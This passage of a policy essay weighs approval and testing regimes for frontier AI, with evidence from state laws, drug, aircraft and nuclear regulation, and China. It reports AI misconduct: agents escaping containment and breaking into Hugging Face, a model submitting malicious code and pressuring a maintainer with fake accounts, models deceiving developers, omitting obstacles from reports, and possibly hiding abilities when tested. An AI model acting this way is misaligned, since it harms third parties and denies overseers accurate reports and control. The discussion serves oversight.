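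Capture can also happen after the law passes, and a narrow rule that covers few companies increases the risk. An agency that supervises five to ten companies will depend on them for information and hire from them, and its officials will get to know their staff well. Castro expects AI companies to compete "less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning". Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the models. He is also wary of private testers, because banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators on their rigor, assigning good ones to developers at random, and paying them from a common fund. That would weaken a developer's influence over its evaluator, but not over the agency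 that rates the evaluators.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute argues that an approval agency would probably lead to regulatory capture, politicized decisions and legal uncertainty. Yet he considers the administration's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 worse in some ways than an "FDA for AI", because a formal agency would at least have to give public reasons, hear appeals and answer to Congress. He still considers FDA-style approval undesirable for AI, and wants Congress to pass a law with clear criteria, limited to significant risks.

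### What happens to open-weight models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). More than 200 companies and other organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open models.

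The letter argues that open weights let a hospital or a factory run a model on its own computers, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Outside researchers can also examine the model and find its flaws. The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace altered versions, but they warn against "premature restrictions".

Many of the signatories would profit from the spread of open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and Meta and Mistral publish models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they sell access to closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

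An approval rule could end some open releases even if it didn't mention them. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can pass a review by adding safeguards, such as a monitor that catches dangerous requests. But MacCarthy (2026) acknowledges in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. The director of research at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model altered in this way how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. A careful regulator would therefore have to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and would have to reject it if it was dangerous enough in that state, however responsible its developer was.

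Supporters reply that most open models would fall well below that line. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system that lets a developer publish more capable models as it shows they are safe. Writing for Anthropic in July, Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and opposed banning them as a category. He wants the same tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and no tests for less capable ones from startups and universities. This reply depends on where officials set the line. If they set it low, small open-source teams would face the cost of review and a test they could not pass by adding safeguards.

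The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The open letter holds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and a16z's roadmap claims that AI adds no net risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens both attackers and defenders. That may be true of software, because owners can often fix flawed programs quickly. Amodei expects biology to favor attackers, because someone with a capable model might quickly weaponize a virus from widely available materials, while the defense would take years. If he is right, there is a case for reviewing open models for biological abilities even if a16z is right about cybersecurity.

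Castro adds that foreign developers will keep publishing models whatever American law requires. MacCarthy answers that the government could bar American cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face from carrying a model that had failed its review. This would stop most legitimate businesses from using the model, but they are not the main danger, and a determined attacker could get a copy abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore copies are the real enforcement problem. Amodei likewise writes that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's participation.

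### Models that stay inside the company

Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use their own models internally. A barrier to release would not reduce those risks. It would also give a company more time to use an advanced model for its own research and increase its lead before outside experts could examine the model.

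Events soon strengthened her argument. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

These incidents do not show that release is safe. In *Locked Down*, Leicht regards the pattern as temporary. The accidents happened at a few safety-conscious organizations because only they have had models this capable so far, but he expects less careful developers and malicious users to get similar models later.

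The usual reply is to extend the rules to internal use. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole, including its security and its checks on employees who might sabotage or steal a model. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, sees merit in requiring an evaluation before a developer uses an internal model to build its successor, but he asks who would decide whether the model had passed.

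These are mostly duties to report and to allow inspections, and they could exist without any approval rule. A rule requiring approval before any internal use would be hard to apply, because a developer has to run a model to test it. The objection therefore holds against a rule that covers only release. Continuous inspection could fill the gap, but it requires skilled inspectors with access to each company, which is realistic only for a handful of developers.

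### Whom the public blames

Ross Marchand, head of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argued in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that requiring approval gives too much power to very risk-averse people. He quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson, two scholars who wrote in 2007 that a "fearful regulator" slows every stage of a review and demands unnecessary tests to protect himself. If an official approves a model that causes a disaster, the victims and the press will know whom to blame, but the people whom a delayed model would have helped will probably never learn of it.

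Officials who are blamed more for disasters than for lost benefits may block models that are worth releasing. Suppose a model offers $5 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. Releasing it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1 percent. An official who expects full blame for a disaster, but blame for only a tenth of any lost benefits, will act as if the benefits were $500 million. He will refuse the model if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent, even though releasing it is worthwhile up to 1 percent.

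But companies have the opposite bias. A developer that collects the whole $5 billion, and would pay only $25 billion of the damage, expects to gain from a release if the chance of disaster is below 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the official is ten times too strict and the company is twenty times too lax. Other numbers could reverse the comparison, so the official's bias alone does not show that the company should decide.

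A law could make officials less overly cautious by changing what happens if they do nothing. Under Anthropic's framework, a company could release its model unless the agency acted, so an official could not block a model by delaying. In one version, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to persuade a court. But this is a power to prohibit a release, like the one in the Romney bill, rather than an approval requirement in the strict sense. It also shifts some of the blame, and so some of the excess caution, to the evaluators.

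### Whether a narrow rule would stay narrow

The replies to objections about officials' knowledge, entry costs and small open-source teams all depend on the rule being limited to a few severe risks and a handful of companies. Loesel (2026), writing for the James Madison Institute, argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that such limits would not last. If a company needs an official's consent to earn money from a model, the official can add conditions. The first might be safeguards against cyber weapons, but a later administration might require the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites China, where a light duty to register algorithms grew into licensing.

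American agencies face courts and elections that Chinese regulators do not, so the Chinese example is weak evidence. But some supporters plan for the rules to expand. Anthropic wants an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and expects the list of risks to need adjusting. Amodei writes that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps soon. They have a good reason to want rules that can change, since a fixed threshold soon covers the wrong models.

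Congress could write the list of risks into the law and let the agency adjust only the technical thresholds. The agency could then update the thresholds as training got cheaper, without gaining power over the opinions a model expresses. But it could not address a new kind of danger missing from the list until Congress acted.

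## Requiring tests but not approval, and what tests can show

People who favor the middle position, mandatory testing without a government veto, take the dangers as seriously as supporters of approval do, but they doubt that any official yet knows enough to say which models are safe.

### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and later joined OpenAI. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the government regulate whole companies instead of single models. Ball published *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline and only approved companies could use GPT-5.6. He argued that the administration had no standard for a safe model, so officials would refuse every general release until they had one. Instead, both models were on general sale by July 9, though there was still no public standard.

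His other reasons for distrusting a veto have held up better. Developers learn which safeguards work by watching large numbers of people use a model, so a regulator that holds a model back also delays that evidence. A frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and every week of review shortens that period. Ball also fears a future in which only the government and a few powerful companies can use the best AI.

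Ball would start from the safety frameworks that large developers already publish, which describe the dangers each company tests for and how it plans to address them. Outside auditors would check whether the company follows its framework and how it controls the AI it uses to build more AI. He prefers private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, because they could pay higher salaries, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad than a federal agency could. A company might need the auditors' certificate to operate, or the certificate might only bring benefits, such as protection in lawsuits or access to government contracts.

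Ball leaves open whether a company would need a certificate to operate or would only be rewarded for having one, and that choice determines how far his plan differs from licensing. If the certificate is required, whoever can withdraw it has power over the whole company close to that of a licensing authority, even though nobody approves each model. If it only brings rewards, a company that is rich enough can do without them.

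OpenAI's proposal gives the government a larger role in testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the company's June 2026 blueprint clause by clause. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

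Ball thought the blueprint was reasonable. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that the tests would not turn into a licensing regime if a civilian agency ran them, mostly without classification. Openness does help, because a developer and outside experts can dispute a finding they can read, which they cannot do with the secret benchmark in the June executive order.

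### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have enacted the disclosure part of this program. Lawmakers estimate that these states together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

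The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments it makes for models it uses internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this wording.

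| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

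Under these laws, the developer chooses the tests and the thresholds, and no state official runs any tests. The developer can publish its results when it releases the model, so nobody outside the company has time to react beforehand. It can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company whose model crossed one of its own limits could apparently raise the limit, release the model and explain the change up to 30 days later.

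The duty to report incidents also has gaps. A "critical safety incident" has to involve death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. A break-in by an AI agent at another company, like the one by OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face in July 2026, may not meet any of these conditions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

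Tests before release also come too late to prevent accidents during development. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a news report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong. Audits and reports on internal use could address this problem.

Illinois is the only state to require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer and its auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, although the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. The auditor lists every material departure from the law's requirements, and the company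 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord are not backed by any such legal duties.

Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told its officials to study the use of private verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act.

An audit of this kind shows whether a company kept its promises, not whether its model is safe. The state laws leave developers "grading their own homework", according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, whose author works with Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. The article proposes that independent organizations test the model itself and that CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts, set the acceptable level of risk.

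Ball accepts that the objection is legitimate but replies that nobody knows how to write an excellent safety standard yet, and that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one. Auditors working inside several companies would learn quickly, and after a few years they or a government agency might be able to write a common standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, similarly says the law is valuable because it will produce evidence for later policies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

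This is a reasonable starting point. But a law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks penalizes a company that falls short of strict promises and spares one that promised little. If the law stays in this form for long, lawyers will advise developers to write vague frameworks. The common standard that Ball treats as a later possibility is therefore needed fairly soon.

### Whether a test without a veto changes anything

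Khan's main objection to OpenAI's blueprint is that a mandatory test that cannot stop a release is close to advice. She calls this a government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. If testing showed that a model could help cause a catastrophe, publishing the finding would not prevent the release, and a lawsuit afterward would not undo the damage.

The deadline rule makes this worse. Suppose five developers each release three models a year, and CAISI has one team that needs six weeks for each evaluation. The team can finish at most eight of the 15, so at least seven models would be released without a completed evaluation. CAISI's budget is also far below the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs to carry out the administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission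 with a limited extension when CAISI is late. She also asks why private assessors are needed, since there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could assess them directly without depending on them for fees.

Others doubt that outside monitoring can work without penalties. In September 2026 Amodei compared monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluation group, to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

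Supporters of testing without a veto can answer that publishing test results brings its own penalties. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to defend that decision in court if someone used the model in an attack. Ball expects large corporations to avoid developers that lack a certificate and insurers to be reluctant to cover them. Officials could also cite a bad result as evidence for using whatever emergency powers they have. An agreed way of judging results might also restrain officials. One source told Axios that a shared scale for rating jailbreaks might have prevented the June export controls on Anthropic.

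That answer is convincing for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer usually still has time to add safeguards or withdraw it. It fails for open weights with severe dangers, because customers, insurers and judges can react only after the weights are public. Khan similarly considers disclosure and liability workable for most of the blueprint but weakest for catastrophes. A law could keep the testing rule for most models and let officials block a release only if a test had found a severe danger and nobody could reverse the release.

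OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns Congress that if the override came first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system worked. Congress could pass the override in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors.

### How a test can miss a dangerous model

A published warning and a government veto both depend on accurate tests. Tests usually measure either what a model can do, such as break into a network, or what it tends to do, such as lie to its users. The two kinds are prone to different errors.

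Tests of what a model can do tend to underestimate it. Testers have to find the right instructions, give the model suitable software and let it work for long enough. If it fails, the test shows only that it failed under those conditions, and a patient attacker may get better results. The problem grows as developers rely on giving models more computing time, a trend that Tillman (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, says strains evaluations. An attacker who expects to steal $10 million can afford to spend $100,000 on a single attempt, but an agency that tests 15 models on hundreds of tasks cannot spend that much on each test.

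A model may also detect that it is being tested. In a test of its tendencies, it might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, and in a test of its abilities, it might deliberately do badly. The testers may not notice that the model is acting differently because of the test.

The evidence on what tests can show is mixed. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's report, found that this did not reduce the rate of attacks, so the model does not seem to have attacked because it believed nothing was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often but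 said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Models also change after the test. A developer can train a model further, and its customers can connect it to new tools or to other models. The state laws require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Ball expects some models to eventually learn continuously, so that their weights change every day and differ between users. A certificate for a fixed set of weights would then mean little, which is one reason he favors auditing the company.

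Some dangers have no accepted test. Khan lists loss of control over AI and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of its successors. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop these tests with the companies whose models it tests. Some cooperation is unavoidable because most experts work for the developers, but whoever defines the tests largely decides which models count as dangerous. Khan therefore wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

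### Two results from late 2026

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published one of the clearest results so far on what tests can detect, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It tested OpenAI's models on a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practicing attacks. The designers had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

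A test that one generation of models always fails and the next always passes measures a real difference between them, but it can quickly stop being useful. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network. Eight months later, the hardest range could no longer distinguish between the best models, so the institute will need a harder one to tell whether the next generation is more dangerous.

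The test conditions make it hard to say what the result means for a real company. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the designers had intended. These conditions made the attack easier than it would be for an ordinary OpenAI customer attacking an alert company. The result gives officials better evidence of what a thief could do after stealing the weights and removing the safeguards.

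The result also does not settle whether OpenAI should have released the models. The institute believes it supports the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gives both, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision to release depends on how well the safeguards work, which this test did not measure. To make that decision, a licensing official would have needed a second set of tests with the safeguards on.

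Internal tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra raised concerns about the model's tendencies. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after the tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

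This is good evidence for the middle position, since a test led a company to give up a planned product even though no one else had the legal power to block it. It is weaker evidence that the test was accurate. OpenAI applied its own standard, and without a published score and pass mark, outsiders cannot judge whether the model was dangerous or how close it came to passing. The public is also more likely to learn that a company shelved a model than that it passed a doubtful one.

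The next decision, about the replacement, was hard. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. The improvement in the office tasks may be real, but a model that was better at noticing tests could have produced similar scores.

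### What an imperfect test would tell a regulator

Even a fairly accurate test gives many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 5 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest.

On average, the test catches 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models and wrongly flags 9.5 of the 95 others. About a third of the 14 flagged models are therefore dangerous (4.5 ÷ 14, or 32 percent). The test misses one dangerous model for every 200 models tested.

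A pass leaves less doubt than a warning here. Of the 86 models that pass, an average of 0.5 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. A warning raises it to 32 percent, which justifies a closer look, but the model is still probably safe.

The results change considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Models flagged per 100 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed per 200 |
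|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 dangerous; test catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 14 | 32% | 1 |
| Only 1 in 100 dangerous | 11 | 8% | 0.2 |
| 20 in 100 dangerous | 26 | 69% | 4 |
| 5 in 100 dangerous, but test catches only 50% | 12 | 21% | 5 |
| 5 in 100 dangerous, and only models flagged twice count | 5 | 81% | 2 |

The fourth row shows what could happen if dangerous models learned to recognize tests and hide their abilities. Five times as many dangerous models would get through, but the number of warnings would barely change, so a regulator watching that number would not notice.

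The last row shows what happens if every flagged model takes a second test that is equally accurate and has unrelated errors. Most false alarms disappear, but about twice as many dangerous models pass as with one test. The assumption of unrelated errors is also optimistic, because a model that fools the first test by recognizing artificial networks will probably fool a second test that uses one too.

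These errors affect both policies. Under an approval rule, a regulator that refused every flagged model would block about two harmless models for each dangerous one, and the earlier comparison of a review's benefits and drawbacks should include the loss from those delays. Under a testing rule without a veto, developers would know that most warnings were false, and each would have a commercial reason to believe that its own was false. The best response to a first warning under either policy is to run more tests.

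At 15 frontier models a year, missing one in every 200 would mean missing one about every 13 years. That rate sounds tolerable if the developer can still withdraw the missed model, but much less so if the model has open weights and can help someone make a biological weapon.

Nobody knows the tests' error rates, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous to try them on. A testing body could build a substitute by hiding abilities in some models behind passwords and asking a separate team to find them. If the team found 18 of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 70 to 97 percent. This would measure only how well testers find abilities that other people have hidden, which may be easier than finding abilities that a model conceals on its own.

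## What approval has cost and achieved in other industries and in China

Supporters of approval for AI point to the safety of airliners, and opponents point to drugs that reached patients late and reactors that were never built. Approval in those industries has a record going back decades, and China has reviewed generative AI services before launch since 2023.

| Regime | What the authority approves | Main evidence | Length of review |
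|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Each drug, for a stated use | Trials in patients | 8 to 12 months |
| US aircraft | Each design, then its production | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | About 5 years for the Boeing 737 MAX |
| US nuclear reactors | Construction and operation | Analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents | About 4 years for the Vogtle reactors in Georgia |
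| Chinese generative AI | Each service offered to the public | The company's own tests, then officials' tests | About 2 months in Beijing |

### Drugs

An American drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests, then asks the FDA for permission to try the drug on people. Human trials usually have three phases, which grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The trials take much longer than the FDA's review. After the company applies for approval, the agency aims to decide within about a year, or eight months if the drug promises a large improvement.

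The FDA's best-known success was delaying approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety, and doctors abroad discovered the harm while she waited. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States. The delay protected Americans because patients in other countries took the drug first. An AI regulator could count on learning about harms this way only if a comparable model were already in use elsewhere.

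After thalidomide, Congress required proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had not passed the same law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found a steeper decline in the United States, so regulation probably explains part of the American decline.

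In the same years, the physician William Wardell showed that many drugs reached patients in Britain before those in the United States, which he called the "drug lag". Some American patients suffered because of the lag, but they were not always worse off without a drug. Practolol, a British heart drug not available in the United States, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

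The lag later disappeared. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's median review of new drugs from 2001 to 2010 took 322 days, compared with 366 at the European agency. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the 1992 law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cut this gain by no more than about 56,000 years.

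*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. Daniel Carpenter wrote the paper with two colleagues, and supporters of AI licensing often cite his theory of approval. Reviewers also miss some dangers altogether. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. According to an estimate led by one of the agency's own scientists, the drug had caused tens of thousands of heart attacks by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004.

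The life-year figures are the strongest evidence that delay can cause deaths, but they compare a fast review with a slow one and do not show what would happen without any review. For AI, they support paying for enough reviewers more than abolishing the veto. The calculation would also be hard to repeat for AI, because a late general-purpose model delays thousands of small benefits and perhaps a few large ones, whereas a late cancer drug has identifiable patients and a measurable effect on survival.

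### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves an aircraft's design, then separately approves the factory's ability to build copies of it. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people but did not result from a faulty airliner design. Nobody can say how much design approval contributed to the earlier record, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and crash investigations all improved too.

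The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approval can fail when the maker does much of the checking. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees make technical findings on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to examine everything. It delegated most of the certification work on the MAX to Boeing employees.

Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA specialists who needed to reassess it did not fully understand the change. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the new model, and the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

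The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the model for 20 months. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the agency had known too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA.

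A long review therefore did not guarantee that officials understood the riskiest part of the design. AI regulators would face the same shortage of specialists, and developers would have similar reasons to present a new model as a minor update. An independent auditor would face less pressure than a Boeing employee did, but would still depend on the developer for information.

### Nuclear reactors

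The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the construction and operation of reactors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests the NRC as a model for preventing AI accidents, since reactors must have features that limit the damage if something goes wrong. The equivalents for AI would include keeping a model off the internet and preventing anyone from copying it out of the laboratory.

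No accident at an American commercial nuclear reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, although one reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. A low number of deaths is weak evidence that a regulator has struck the right balance, because it can also result from building fewer reactors.

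The decision not to build more reactors also led to deaths, because power companies burned more coal and gas instead. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. A larger American program would have prevented more, and some of those deaths should count as a harm of strict regulation.

It is hard to say how many American nuclear reactors went unbuilt because of licensing, since it was only one reason construction stopped. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and gas later became cheap. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed the rising cost of American plants partly to safety requirements and partly to falling productivity on building sites. At Vogtle, the owners waited four years for licenses for two new reactors, from 2008 to 2012,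 then took another eleven years to build the first and bring it into service.

The review itself can be a barrier to a new kind of reactor. NuScale applied for approval of its small reactor design at the end of 2016 and got final certification in January 2023. The company said it had spent more than $500 million on the application. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2024 to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, and an executive order in 2025 set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

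Even an 18-month review would be too slow for AI, since a model would be obsolete before the review ended. The 2024 law is more useful as a lesson for AI because it shows that Congress can give an agency a duty not to needlessly hold back what it regulates. Such a duty may offset the excess caution that opponents of approval expect.

### China's filing system

China reviews the same kind of product that an American AI regulator would. Its 2023 rules cover generative AI services offered to the public that could influence opinion or "mobilize" society. In practice, this includes most chatbots and image generators.

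Most public services go through two filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a company files its algorithm with the national Cyberspace Administration and its generative AI service with the provincial office. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes the algorithm filing as mostly a formality and the generative AI filing as a real examination:

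1. The company tests its own service and submits the results, with its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
2. It gives provincial officials accounts so that they, or contractors, can test the model before launch.
3. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
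4. Once the authorities accept the filing, the service can open to the public.

Scholars disagree about whether China's registration requirement counts as licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang emphasizes that companies only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's description fits the interviews better, because a company cannot launch until officials stop asking for changes, even though it cannot formally fail.

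China's history partly supports Loesel's warning that light duties grow. Its 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch, whereas the filing for generative AI comes before launch. But some requirements have become lighter. An app that only uses a model already on file now needs just a local registration, so officials don't have to fully review every small product.

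### What the Chinese reviewers test

The tests follow a national standard that took effect in November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, discrimination, and violations of copyright and privacy. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31, and at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings.

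The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions. The rules also cover training data, an approach that ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes as "safe in, safe out". A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

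This gives Chinese officials a numerical threshold for approval, which American proposals mostly lack, but it measures what a model writes, not what it can do. None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to break into networks or design a pathogen. A 90 percent pass rate also makes sense only when each failure does little harm. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, suggest that officials may have relaxed because a chatbot's bad answer reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. Allowing a 10 percent failure rate would be reckless if each failure gave a user working instructions for a weapon.

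### How many services pass, and how fast

Singer and Sheehan report 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025, for a total of 748. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports a total of 1,245 filings, plus 955 registered apps, by October 31, 2026. The 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026 average about 50 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025.

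Chinese officials publish only approvals. In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet counted 305 models, about 45 percent of them approved, according to Bit Wise. Of the roughly 168 others, up to 60 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted a public launch. The remaining models, at least 108, were waiting, had given up, or had never applied, and outsiders don't know how many were in each group.

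In Beijing, the average filing time fell from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), even as officials handled more applications. One reason is that the city offers companies individual guidance. By July it had four service stations that check application papers in advance for free, as Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026) reported. Some companies may still wait much longer than average, and those in other provinces may get less help.

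### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

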